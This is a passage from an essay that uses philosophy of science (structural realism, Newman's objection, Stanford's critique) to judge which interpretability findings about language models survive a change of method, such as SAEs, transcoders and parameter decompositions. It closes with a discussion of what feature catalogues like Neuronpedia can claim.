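The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues concerns the same kind of change, from one network to another. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, published in 2026, reports that some of the evidence for the hypothesis was an artefact of the similarity measures. Larger networks can receive higher similarity scores even when their representations don't correspond, so the researchers calibrated each score against scores for shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared. Networks still matched in which inputs were close neighbours, but not in how close those inputs were.

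Tasks can also impose a geometry. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), many studies have found that small networks trained to add numbers modulo *P* arrange the numbers evenly around a circle. The theory of *neural collapse* predicts instead that a trained classifier will make all *P* classes equally distant from one another, which takes *P* − 1 dimensions. For the seven days of the week, every pair would then have a cosine of −1/6, so the arrangement would not show the order of the days, whereas a circle keeps the order that the task requires.

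Training data can also make networks agree. Bhalla and colleagues build on work that derives curved shapes in language models from symmetries in the statistics of text. If that derivation is right, networks trained on similar text should develop similar shapes, and their agreement would be evidence about the text.

### The four findings by method

In the table, "open" means that none of the studies discussed here provides a result. No finding has a result in every column. The column for parameter components has the fewest, and switching to those units would be the hardest test of structural realism. The studies are also less independent than they look, because the work by Bhalla, Feucht and Bushnaq all comes from Goodfire, and the Bhalla and Feucht papers share many authors.

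| Finding | Neurons or heads | Directions and shapes in activations | SAE latents | Transcoder latents | Parameter components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | A family ordered by orientation, with gaps | Open | More curves fill in gaps; the wiring is open | Open | Open |
| Weekdays | Neurons that add, but none identified for the ring | Ring at the position of the day, but not where the model adds (Feucht and colleagues) | Ring spread over many latents; SAEs agree on shapes but not on latents (Bhalla and colleagues) | Open | Open |
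| Addition | Heuristics, later 28 neurons grouped by period (Feucht and colleagues) | Circles of several periods; the straight part of the helix not retested | Open | Rough size and last digit, in a different model | Open |
| Attention | One head per behaviour, now doubtful | Open | Open | Hard to include | Subcomponents that span heads (Bushnaq and colleagues); some head roles recovered in GPT-2 small |

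## Is the survival of geometry guaranteed by the methods themselves?

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rebuild a network's activations. If it succeeds, the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the distances and angles among them must be close too. A critic can therefore say that the ring of weekdays survives a change of SAE because every SAE is trained to rebuild the same activations. This is the most serious objection to structural realism about networks, because Worrall's argument depends on relations that might not have survived if the world had been different.

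### How much a good reconstruction must preserve

Let *x* and *y* be two activations, and suppose that an SAE rebuilds each of them with an error no longer than *e*. Write the rebuilt vectors as *x* + *a* and *y* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the errors. Their inner product is

(*x* + *a*) · (*y* + *b*) = *x* · *y* + *x* · *b* + *a* · *y* + *a* · *b*

An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the last three terms change the original value by at most

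*e*|*x*| + *e*|*y*| + *e*²

For vectors of length 1 and *e* = 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21. On the invented ring of weekdays, days one step apart have an inner product of 0.623 and days two steps apart have −0.223. The errors could lower the first to 0.413 and raise the second to −0.013, but the first would still be larger, so we could still read off the order of the week. This is true as long as *e* is below about 0.19.

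Bhalla and colleagues accept that SAEs that reconstruct well must preserve the geometry of the activations. They write that the real issue is whether the SAEs organise that geometry in a useful and interpretable way.

The guarantee is weaker for real SAEs than in the example. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. At that threshold, the typical error is 0.39 (the square root of 0.15) times an activation's typical distance from the average. The bound is then about 0.92, which excludes very little when inner products run from −1 to 1. But the bound describes the worst case, where each error points along the other activation. Errors in random directions would hardly change the inner products, since random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Real errors probably lie between these extremes, because a linear function of the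 original activation can predict much of what an SAE misses.

A low reconstruction error protects small shapes less than large ones. Suppose that all activations have length 1 but the weekdays differ only by their position on a ring of radius 0.15, because most of each activation encodes the rest of the sentence. Neighbouring days are then 0.13 apart. An SAE with *e* = 0.1 misses only 1% of each vector's squared length, yet it could move two neighbouring days onto the same point. Since the SAE could destroy a ring this small, checking whether the ring survives is a real test, and we need to know the size of both the ring and the error to judge how hard that test is.

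### Saving only the phenomena

Structural realists about physics face a similar complaint, that they keep only the phenomena and call them structure. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen defended *constructive empiricism*, a form of anti-realism. Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, describes it as the view that to accept a theory is to believe only that it has an empirically correct model, or roughly that it gets everything observable right. A constructive empiricist can explain the survival of Fresnel's equations without realism, because the equations fitted the phenomena and any acceptable successor had to fit them too. Anti-realists can also be interested in structure. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, notes that van Fraassen named his own view "empiricist structuralism".

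The charge is more serious in interpretability than in physics. Nobody could observe Fresnel's ether, but anyone with a copy of a network can print its activations and compute every inner product. The geometry of a layer is part of the data that an SAE has to fit, just as the 5.8% of light that glass reflects is part of the data that a theory of optics has to fit. An instrumentalist therefore already believes in the geometry. We can check whether the weekdays form a ring by looking at the activations, without an argument from the history of interpretability methods.

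### What each training target fixes

Not every method has activations as its target, so it matters which geometry each target fixes.

Researchers normally train a transcoder to match an MLP's output, so a successful transcoder must preserve the geometry of the outputs. But it can lose anything in the input that the MLP ignores. If an MLP used only a month's number, a perfect transcoder's latents might contain no trace of the ring of months. The ring would still be in the residual stream, which the transcoder adds to but doesn't replace.

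VPD's subcomponents and remainder sum exactly to the original weights, so at full strength they give the original network, with the same activations by definition. But when the unimportant subcomponents are weakened, the loss compares only the network's final predictions with the original ones. In their main run, Bushnaq and colleagues included no loss term for the hidden activations, those between the input and the output.

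Even so, this target fixes some geometry. VPD doesn't change the model's output vectors, so the reasoning behind Roeder and colleagues' theorem gives a stronger result here. If the original and weakened networks give the same probabilities, the difference between their final activations is perpendicular to the difference between any two output vectors. The model has 50,277 output vectors in 768 dimensions. If their differences span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so the final activations must be identical, not just linearly related. The argument assumes identical predictions, which VPD only approximates, and it doesn't extend to earlier layers.

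Bushnaq and colleagues measured the error in the hidden activations anyway. The mean squared error was 0.41 when they weakened the unimportant subcomponents at random, and 0.85 when they multiplied each subcomponent by its importance, which removes those with an importance of zero. In a separate run, they added a penalty on errors in the hidden activations, which reduced the error under random weakening by only about a fifth, to 0.33. They left the penalty out of the main run because a decomposition that rebuilt hidden activations perfectly would also rebuild interference from superposition that makes no difference to the output.

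This result comes closer than any other so far to showing geometry that survives without being a training target. But VPD's training indirectly favours the original hidden activations. Each step alters a random selection of the 24 weight matrices and leaves the others alone, so an altered matrix often feeds an unaltered one, which learned to work with the original activations. We also can't tell from a squared error what happened to any particular shape, because the errors might be spread evenly over all directions or concentrated in the plane of the weekdays.

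| Method | Training target | Geometry that success fixes | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | The activations of one layer | Distances and angles in that layer, within the error | Angles between decoder vectors; how one layer leads to the next |
| Transcoder, ordinary training | The output of an MLP | Distances and angles among the MLP's outputs | Anything in the input that the MLP ignores; angles between latents' vectors |
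| Transcoder, trained on the final output | The model's predictions | The final activations | The outputs of the replaced MLPs |
| VPD, everything at full strength | The original weights | All activations, exactly | How the weights divide into subcomponents |
| VPD, unimportant subcomponents weakened | The model's predictions | The final activations | Hidden activations, apart from indirect pressure |

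The critic's account also fits the comparisons between random seeds, where transcoders agreed less once their training fixed only the final output.

### What no training target fixes

The critic's explanation doesn't cover everything a structural realist might believe in. These targets leave out at least three kinds of relation: relations among dictionary vectors, causal relations between units, and the effects of moving an activation along a curve.

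The two weekday dictionaries reconstructed the same ring from differently arranged vectors, so reconstruction doesn't fix the angles between dictionary vectors. If the same arrangement kept appearing under different methods, the critic would need an explanation other than reconstruction.

Li and colleagues found that latents with similar directions tend to occur in the same documents. The method may not guarantee this result, but they compared it with shuffled labels, which is an easy test to pass. Two latents with similar vectors will respond to similar activations whatever the network has learned, and similar activations often come from similar documents. A dictionary of random vectors might show some of the same tendency, so it would be a better baseline.

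The loss of an SAE or transcoder also contains no term for the influence of one latent on another. VPD comes closer, because its training requires that weakening unimportant subcomponents not change the predictions, but it doesn't require any particular subcomponent to influence another. Cao and colleagues found weight pieces that played the roles of known attention heads in GPT-2 small. They thus recovered causal relations that their training target hadn't specified, although they knew where to look.

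The main evidence for movement along a curve is the steering experiment by Bhalla and colleagues, who also tried it on tasks such as naming a colour from its six-character hex code. The smooth changes in the model's answers are weak evidence on their own, because these networks compute continuous functions, so a small enough step in the activations always causes a small change in the probabilities. Answers that came in the right order over a longer path would be stronger evidence. Moving around the ring from Monday to Thursday should make the model answer Tuesday and then Wednesday on the way, while a straight line across the ring might not.

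An edit's effect is a fact about the network, so it can't depend on which method a researcher prefers. But predictions based on a method's description of the network can be wrong. If researchers correctly predicted an edit's effect using one method, and a later method with different units led to the same prediction, the correct prediction would have survived a change of method in which it could have been lost.

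### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers can test what a method guarantees by applying it where there is no learned structure to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of many sizes, after randomising the models' weights in several ways. In many settings, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained on the real models, and their latents received similar interpretability scores from an automatic pipeline. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract features are. Abstractness matters because a latent can detect a single word with very little computation by the network, since the word is already in the input.

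Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. One baseline had fixed random decoder vectors while the rest of the SAE learned, and another had fixed random encoder vectors. In a third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder vectors could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, each SAE had 73,728 latents and trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives their summary scores for the comparison.

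| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing (how well single latents match known concepts) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (how precisely edits to latents change the model's answers) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen baseline, which lost about 6% of the reconstruction, is only partly random, because its constraint leaves room for a lot of learning. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and also have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to it. Two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The comparison still undermines any argument that a dictionary is correct because it scores well, since a dictionary that had to stay near a random one scored almost as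 well.

An experiment on artificial data is more directly relevant to structural realism. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random feature vectors in 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, one of those three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent. The fourth design, ordinary TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all from among the most frequent.

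These data had a true list of units, and most of the SAE designs missed nearly all of it while capturing about two thirds of the variance. A researcher who compared such SAEs without knowing the true list might find that their overall geometry matched much better than their units. The data would still have real units, so it would be false to conclude that only the geometry was real. The same pattern in a language model therefore can't show that the model has no definite units.

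The network still learned the ring of weekdays during training. In a network with random weights, the names of the seven days would start out as unrelated vectors at nearly equal distances from one another. Projected onto a plane, they could fall in any of 360 circular orders around the centre, counting mirror images as the same, so the calendar order would come up by chance once in 360 attempts. A good SAE keeps a large ring that is already in the activations, but its training target doesn't create one.

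### Newman's objection

The critic argues that the surviving structure was too easy to preserve. Newman raised a more basic objection in 1928, that we can find any given bare structure in any collection with enough members. He was responding to Bertrand Russell, who had claimed the year before that we can know only the structure of the physical world.

Many structural realists express a theory's structural content with its *Ramsey sentence*. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, uses an example from Grover Maxwell. Take the theory that if a radium atom decays, a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks. To form the Ramsey sentence, we keep the word for what we can observe, the click, and replace "radium atom" and "decays" with variables. The result is "There are two properties such that, if anything has both, there is a click."

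Newman objected that a set of things has any structure we like, if it has enough members. For example, we can assign a spoon, a key, a coin, a stamp, a button, a candle and a pebble, in that order, to the seven angles of the weekday ring, and define the "closeness" of two objects as the cosine of the angle between them. The spoon and the key then have a closeness of 0.623, the spoon and the coin have −0.223, and every pair's value matches that of the corresponding pair of weekdays. The 14 rotations and reflections of the ring leave these values unchanged, so the 5,040 possible assignments give 360 different closeness relations, all with the structure of the week.

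Votsis gives a general proof in the same way, by matching the members of one set with members of another and copying the relation across. So if we say only that some relation arranges a network's hidden parts in a ring of seven, we say no more than that the network has at least seven parts. Russell admitted the mistake in a letter to Newman.

Ketland thinks philosophers often overstate the objection, and he quotes a summary by Worrall as an example. A Ramsey sentence implies more than how many things there are, because it keeps the theory's observable content. According to the theorem Ketland cites, the sentence is true if and only if the theory has an empirically correct model with the right number of unobservable things. Someone who believes the Ramsey sentence therefore believes what van Fraassen believes, plus a claim about how many unobservable things there are. Ketland concludes that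 this kind of structural realism is more or less equivalent to constructive empiricism.

### Can a structural realist answer Newman?

Newman allowed that a claim about structure is informative if it concerns a definite relation. Interpretability researchers can easily name one, such as the inner product between a model's activations at a given layer for the names of the days. The claim that these seven vectors form a ring in calendar order could have been false, so Newman's objection doesn't apply to it. But researchers can name this relation because they can compute it, which makes it one of the phenomena. Newman's objection still applies to relations that nobody can read off the activations, such as which mechanisms drive which others.

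Votsis replies that a claim isn't worthless just because we could have derived it without evidence. We can add 133 and 123 on paper, but if we count two piles of 133 and 123 objects, we learn something about the piles. He grants that it is uninformative to say merely that some relation has a given structure, but the structural realist also says that we found the structure by observation and that it belongs to the system we observed. To get from observable relations to unobservable ones, however, Votsis relies on Russell's assumption that the two have the same structure. For networks, the equivalent assumption would be that the arrangement of the activations mirrors the computation. Feucht and colleagues found a case where this fails, since Llama stores the months in a ring but doesn't add months by moving around it.

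Other philosophers restrict which relations count. One proposal admits only *natural* properties and relations, which would exclude the closeness of spoons and keys. Another, from Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, adds claims about necessity, such as the claim that a law connects two properties. Smithson doubts that either reply suits a structural realist. The additions must not be a kind of claim that scientists have often had to withdraw, and the realist must be able to justify them without relying on the parts of the theory that she sets aside.

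Both proposals have trouble with the first requirement. Properties that once seemed natural, such as being green, turned out to be mixtures of several others. Claims about laws change too. Smithson points out that even Fresnel's equations fail for very intense light. Similar things have happened in interpretability. Neurons seemed to be natural units until researchers found polysemantic ones, and VPD's claims about which of a model's subcomponents are unnecessary failed against a strong adversary.

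Smithson's own reply relies on the no-miracles argument. Structural realists believe in unobservable relations because those relations would causally explain a theory's successful predictions. The imposed closeness of a spoon and a key explains nothing, so the argument doesn't support relations of that kind. Smithson admits that this adds a claim that isn't purely structural, but structural realists like Worrall already accept it. The reply seems right as a defence of structural realism against triviality, but it doesn't identify which relations do the explaining in a particular case.

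Researchers can test this directly in a network by changing something and watching the output. But in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, random baselines did as well as trained SAEs even at causal editing, so good editing scores aren't evidence for the relations among a trained SAE's latents in particular. A dictionary that can rebuild the activations can also express many useful edits to them, whether or not its vectors match anything the network uses. A successful intervention therefore counts as evidence only if an equally accurate random dictionary wouldn't have led us to expect its effect.

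The circles that Feucht and colleagues found behind addition are a better candidate. Probes trained on plain sums could also change answers about months, which their training did not guarantee. The same periods also reappeared among neurons, which no interpretability method had trained. But the steering worked only when the circles were magnified, so it isn't clear that the network relies on them in quite this form.

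## Which philosophical position does the record support?

Suppose researchers study a network with one method, and someone then applies a new method with a different training target. People with different philosophical views should disagree about which of the old method's results will carry over, so a change of method can test their views against one another.

### What should carry over

A realist about units believes the network has a definite list of parts, so a better method should find more of them, and two good methods should agree more closely than two poor ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are close to this position, since they define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are, among other things, *ontic* (they refer to real things in the network) and falsifiable. An epistemic structural realist expects the relations between units to survive a change of method, but accepts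 that the units themselves may not.

Worrall is a realist about a theory's equations but not about the entities it posits. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking defended nearly the opposite view, *entity realism*, which requires less commitment to the equations. He argued that physicists should believe in electrons because they can spray electrons at a target to investigate something else, and this ability doesn't depend on any particular theory of electrons. An entity realist about networks would expect the units that researchers can manipulate with predictable effects to survive a change of interpretability method.

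Chakravartty (2004), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, combines parts of both views. He thinks the structures worth believing in are relations between causal properties, which dispose things to behave in certain ways. The volume of a gas, for example, disposes it to reach a higher pressure when heated. Someone who knows such a relation also knows something about the nature of the gas, so Chakravartty rejects Worrall's claim that we can know structures without natures. He still distinguishes structures from natures, because a thing keeps its properties when it isn't displaying them. In a network, a latent that would promote the answer "Austin" if active has that disposition even on a prompt about cooking. His view suggests that what activates a unit, and how it affects other units, should survive a change of method even if the new method draws the unit's boundaries differently.

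Votsis (2012), in *How Not to Be a Realist*, doubts that there is a stable position between structural realism and traditional realism. He argues that realists who claim to know more than structure have not yet shown how they could know it, and that those who drop the claim become structural realists.

An instrumentalist expects only predictive success to carry over from one method to the next, since nobody would adopt a new method that was worse at everything. An instrumentalist can still hold that some explanations are better than others. Méloux and colleagues hold that a network has no single correct explanation, but that which explanation is best is objective once researchers have fixed which questions it must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors.

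The table applies the four positions to an imagined case in which someone divides the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into parameter components and studies how it adds numbers.

| Position | What should carry over from the earlier work on addition |
|---|---|
| Realism about units | The parts that the best earlier method found |
| Epistemic structural realism | The circles, and which quantities influence which, but not necessarily the 28 neurons |
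| Entity realism, and Chakravartty's version of structuralism | Whatever changed the answer predictably when researchers manipulated it |
| Instrumentalism | Correct predictions about the model's answers and about known edits |

### Retention can't decide between the epistemic and ontic versions

Structural realism has only one row because its epistemic and ontic versions lead to the same expectation. Epistemic structural realists think there are things behind the relations but that we can't know what they are like. Ontic structural realists either deny that there are any such things or, more moderately, accept them but deny that they are individuals. Relations should survive a change of theory on all of these views, so their survival can't favour one over another. Worrall's original article didn't clearly distinguish the versions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but he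 later made it clear that he meant the epistemic one.

An ontic structural realist can't sensibly deny that a network's neurons and weights exist. They could deny that there is any further list of features or mechanisms to discover, but geometry that survives a change of method can't establish this, as the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues illustrate. Besides retention, Ladyman's argument for the ontic version relies on the point that an epistemic structural realist still refers to the same entities as the original theory, so the problem of discarded entities remains.

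### Choosing the retained part in hindsight

Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, accuses realists of using the replacement theory to help decide which parts of an old theory deserved belief. If realists call a part right because the later theory kept it, it is no surprise that the right parts survived. Stanford demands criteria that scientists could have applied at the time and that we can apply to our own theories now.

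Stanford argues that scientists have been poor judges of which parts of their theories will survive. Maxwell concluded his treatise on electromagnetism by insisting that when energy travels between bodies, "there must be a medium or substance in which the energy exists" on the way. The biologist August Weismann argued in 1892 that different kinds of cell must contain different hereditary material, because otherwise they could not develop differently. In fact, most cells in a body carry the same genes. Stanford asks why Weismann's claim shouldn't count as a claim about the structure of inheritance. If it does, it is a structural claim that didn't survive.

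A structural realist could answer that only equations count as structure. Stanford's counterexample is Francis Galton's law of ancestral inheritance, according to which a person's two parents together contribute half of the hereditary material, the four grandparents a quarter, the eight great-grandparents an eighth, and so on. Under certain conditions, modern genetics leads to the same average predictions for a population, but geneticists don't think these fractions describe anything fundamental about inheritance. An equation can therefore remain usable after scientists stop believing that it describes how something works.

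Something similar may have happened with the ring of months, which Llama 3.1 8B stores but doesn't use to add. If a structural realist had followed Engels and colleagues in 2024 and chosen the ring as the relation behind the model's correct answers, they would have been right that the ring would survive but wrong, at least for this model, about what it does.

### Naming the retained part in advance

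Votsis (2011), in *The Prospective Stance in Realism*, accepts that scientists can be wrong about which parts of their theories matter, but he doesn't think realists need to rely on scientists' opinions, because what a prediction depends on is a question of inference. Given an equation and a confirmed prediction, we can ask how little we must assume about the equation's terms to derive the prediction. To calculate how much light glass reflects, we need refractive indices but not a mechanical medium, regardless of what Fresnel believed. On this basis, Votsis forecasts that if a more successful theory replaces quantum mechanics, it will have to contain the Schrödinger equation, at least as a limiting case, and keep much of the practical meaning of its terms. Interpretations that have added nothing to the confirmed predictions, such as many-worlds, need not survive.

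The reply shows that we can choose in advance, but not that we will choose well. Stanford (2002), in *No Refuge for Realism*, had already complained that Philip Kitcher's criterion would make every theoretical posit idle. Votsis's criterion depends on knowing the most economical derivation. Fresnel's own derivation used the ether's density, and only later physics showed that something else could replace it. Votsis says it doesn't matter if people discover this only in retrospect, because the inferential relations were there all along. That is true, but it doesn't help someone decide today what to believe.

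Interpretability researchers are better placed than Fresnel because they can intervene on the network to test an assumption. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model answered "February". To predict this, we have to assume that part of the activation carries the sum and that later layers can use it for months as well as numbers, but not that the 28 neurons are basic parts. Votsis's criterion therefore selects a relation that researchers could look for with the next method.

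Votsis also considers two rival explanations of why parts of theories survive. Hasok Chang suggested that they may survive because of human cognitive limitations or because scientists want to keep them. Votsis answers that scientists do give up cherished ideas, such as determinism, when an alternative predicts better. This answer is less reassuring for interpretability, because most of its methods reward sparse, describable units, and Williams and colleagues warn that unexamined assumptions about what makes a good explanation may guide the search for parts. Van Fraassen instead explains survival by fit with the phenomena. Votsis replies that this accounts for continued success but not for how the old theory succeeded.

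He regards underdetermination as a more serious threat to realism, because a very different piece of theory might have worked as well. The two rival algorithms for XOR showed that this threat is real in networks.

### How much should a retained relation change our minds?

We can use probabilities to see why survival counts for so little when a method guarantees it. Suppose we are undecided between two hypotheses, that a relation belongs to the network's computation and that it is a by-product of the methods. We give each a probability of 0.50. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the first hypothesis after a result is

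0.50 × *p* / (0.50 × *p* + 0.50 × *q*)

where *p* is the probability of the result if the relation belongs to the computation, and *q* is its probability if the relation is a by-product. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Result | *p* | *q* | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relation survives that the training target forces to survive | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| A relation survives that no training target forces | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
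| The unforced relation fails to survive | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

In the second row, the calculation is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.86. The forced relation was very likely to survive, but equally so on both hypotheses. Its survival therefore doesn't help us tell which is true, and ten more such results would still leave us at 0.50.

The starting probability matters too. If we start at 0.10 instead of 0.50, the unforced result raises the probability only to 0.40. This is the base-rate objection again, which Worrall disputes in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*. But whatever the starting probability, the unforced result multiplies the odds by six, while the forced one leaves them unchanged.

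### A test for the next change of method

The forecast that Votsis recommends and the need for unforced results together suggest a procedure. This procedure is a reconstruction, since no one seems to have published it as a test of structural realism.

1. Before running the new method, write down a relation that an earlier method found and that no training target forces. State the model, the layer, the position in the text and how close the agreement must be.
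2. Apply a method with a different training target.
3. Run the same analysis on a network with random weights, and again on the real network with shuffled labels.
4. Intervene on the relation and compare the effect with a prediction made beforehand.

Addition is a suitable relation to test. Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that plain sums and month questions share parts of one MLP. A researcher could preregister the prediction that, under VPD, the weight pieces most important for plain sums will largely be the same as those most important for month questions, and will differ from those most important for similar questions that don't need addition. VPD's training doesn't require such an overlap, and its penalty on frequently used pieces even favors splitting a shared piece in two, if the network's structure permits it. VPD has so far worked well only on a small model, so the first trial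 would probably need a small model that can add, and someone would first have to repeat the work on neurons in that model.

The baselines show how much overlap to expect by chance. Méloux and colleagues took their paper's title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without correcting for the large number of comparisons, standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. A network with random weights is the equivalent of the dead salmon. When Méloux and colleagues compared their probe results with those from random networks, they eliminated some false discoveries and found that the remaining effects were much smaller. They still call this comparison a very low bar.

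For the shuffled baseline, the researcher could exchange importance scores only among pieces that the model uses about equally often, so that pieces don't overlap just because they are common. If none of 99 shuffles gives as much overlap as the real scores, shuffling alone would produce such a result about 1 time in 100. The baselines also give a rough estimate of *q* in the formula above. To estimate *p*, the researcher could build small networks that contain a known relation and count how often the method finds it.

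In the last step, the researcher removes the pieces that matter for plain sums. The model should then fail on months, and removing pieces equally important to other tasks should do less damage. If the model still answers month questions correctly, the forecast may still be right, because networks often have redundant paths that take over when one is removed. It is therefore also worth transferring the contribution of these pieces from "6 + 8" to a month question and checking whether the answer becomes "February".

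| Position | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Realism about units | Old units match the new ones no better than random units do, although both sets pass the same interventions |
| Epistemic structural realism | The registered relation is absent, or is just as strong in the baselines |
| Entity realism, and Chakravartty's version | Units that researchers could manipulate have no counterparts with the same causes and effects |
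| Instrumentalism | The relation reappears and correctly predicts interventions that equally accurate random dictionaries don't |

If one relation failed to reappear under a different method, that would refute belief in that relation, but it would take a series of such failures to refute structural realism in general. An instrumentalist could always use a successful relation without believing in it, but couldn't explain why it reappeared when nothing in the method required it. If units also survived the change of method, epistemic structural realism would be too cautious.

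### Worrall's five conditions

Nobody has run this test, so for now we have to judge the existing record by the conditions that Worrall's argument requires.

The old theory succeeded in the case of particular findings. The closest parallel to the bright spot that Fresnel's theory predicted in a disc's shadow is the transfer of probes from plain sums to months, subject to the reservation about magnified circles. Success is less clear for whole SAE dictionaries, since partly random ones score almost as well.

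**Scientists gave up its entities.** This condition is mostly unmet. Researchers still use neurons and latents, and the main argument against today's units is that results differ between runs.

**Identifiable relations survived the change of method.** This condition holds for the circles behind addition, which researchers recovered in the same model with different techniques, and for the ring of weekdays, which appeared across several SAEs. The relation most like an equation in physics would be a pattern of influence between parts, but there is little evidence on whether such patterns survive. For parameter components, the evidence is little more than the attention-head roles that Cao and colleagues recovered.

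The evidence that those relations produced the success is good for the circles behind addition, because the model's sums depend on the neurons that write to those circles, but it is not good for the ring of months. Nobody has shown that the network uses the neighbourhoods that Li and colleagues found across a whole dictionary.

Most of the structure that has survived was guaranteed to survive, because it is the geometry that SAEs are trained to rebuild. Even for addition, some of the agreement was inevitable. An MLP's output is the sum of what its neurons write, so if the output contains circles, some neurons must write to them. Nothing guaranteed that the neurons would fall into one cluster for each period, or that the model would use the same circles for months as for numbers. But these findings are new and come from a single study, and no later method has tested them.

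No finding clearly meets all five conditions, so the record doesn't support epistemic structural realism as a general view of networks. It doesn't support realism about units either, because the convergence its supporters expect hasn't appeared, although VPD's count of subcomponents is stable. Entity realists have a few good examples, including the 28 neurons and the pair of subcomponents behind attention to recent words. However, random dictionaries do as well as trained ones in causal editing, so being able to manipulate a unit isn't enough alone to show that the unit is real.

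Instrumentalism fits most of the evidence about dictionaries. It fits the addition results least well, because researchers used a representation found in one task to change the network's answers in another. For now, the most reasonable position is to treat dictionaries as tools and to believe in particular causal relations where the experiments are good enough. This position is closer to Chakravartty's than to Worrall's, because the relations hold between identified parts of a network and we can learn something about what those parts do from them.

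## What may be claimed for an entry in a feature catalogue?

Even if a dictionary is only a tool, its publishers have to describe its contents, and others have to decide how much of the description to believe. Public catalogues now cover millions of latents, usually with labels a few words long, written by a language model.

### What the catalogues contain

The engineer Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia, an open-source website where users can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors from dozens of language models. Its collections include Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope from a team at Fudan University, and Alibaba's Qwen Scope. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the site also covers older units of analysis, including 8.6 million neurons and more than 36,000 attention heads. When Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, its researchers hoped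 people would use it to tackle practical problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

A typical entry gives the latent's number, its SAE, a label, the passages on which the latent is most active, the words it most promotes or suppresses in the model's output, and its density, the share of tokens on which it is active. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide for users, defines a feature as a "thing that the model knows". This is a realist's definition, but the labelling procedure does not test it. A language model such as GPT-4 generates a description from the passages that activate the latent most. In one of the methods on Neuronpedia, the language model receives 24 tokens around the point of highest activity and the ten words that the latent promotes most.

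Neuronpedia warns users that automatic labels are often inaccurate. It also reports that a newer tool on the site, which translates activations into ordinary English, sometimes produces a label similar to the older method's. Such agreement makes the label more credible, but both methods describe the same vector, so it isn't evidence that the vector is a basic part of the network.

Some labels have scores. Neuronpedia offers a scoring method from the research group EleutherAI, in which a language model reads the label and predicts whether the latent is active in each of 200 passages. The latent is active in half of them, and the score is the average of the model's success rates on the active and inactive halves. Other labels have no score. For example, Neuronpedia has an unscored label for a Llama 3.1 8B latent that supposedly represents "various elements and attributes of software package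 documentation".

Even a high score can be misleading, because most latents are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on 0.058% of tokens, or 580 in a million, and someone using its label predicts correctly on 95% of the active tokens and 99% of the inactive ones. The score is 0.97. But in a million tokens of ordinary text, this person would predict activity correctly 551 times and wrongly 9,994 times, so about 95% of the predictions of activity would be false alarms.

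Bushnaq and colleagues published a different kind of catalogue, a panel for browsing the subcomponents that VPD found in their small language model. It shows the passages on which each subcomponent is important. Many subcomponents have a clear theme. One is active on conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another on words for points in time, such as "December" and "2002". However, the automatic labels missed that two query subcomponents tend to be active on the tokens just after the first token of a text. A labeller that looks for a common theme among words is likely to miss a unit that responds to position.

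### What different claims need

No catalogue seems to grade its claims by the evidence they need, so the grading below is a reconstruction.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "This latent predicts this behaviour on this kind of text" | A test on examples that nobody used to choose or label the latent |
| "These latents together encode the day of the week" | A group that represents the same variable when someone retrains the dictionary |
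| "The model has the day of the week as a part" | Realism about units, with evidence that the network computes with this part |
| "The model has no feature for X" | A complete dictionary |
| "The model has N features" | A complete and unique dictionary |

Claims about prediction need to be tested on fresh examples because a dictionary contains so many latents that some may match the original examples by chance. Suppose a researcher has ten transcripts, labelled honest or deceptive, and looks for a latent that is active on exactly the deceptive ones. A latent with a 50% chance of being active on each transcript, regardless of its content, would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. In a dictionary of 24,576 such latents, we should expect 24 to pass. If the researcher tests those 24 on ten new transcripts, there is about a 2% chance that any of them will pass again.

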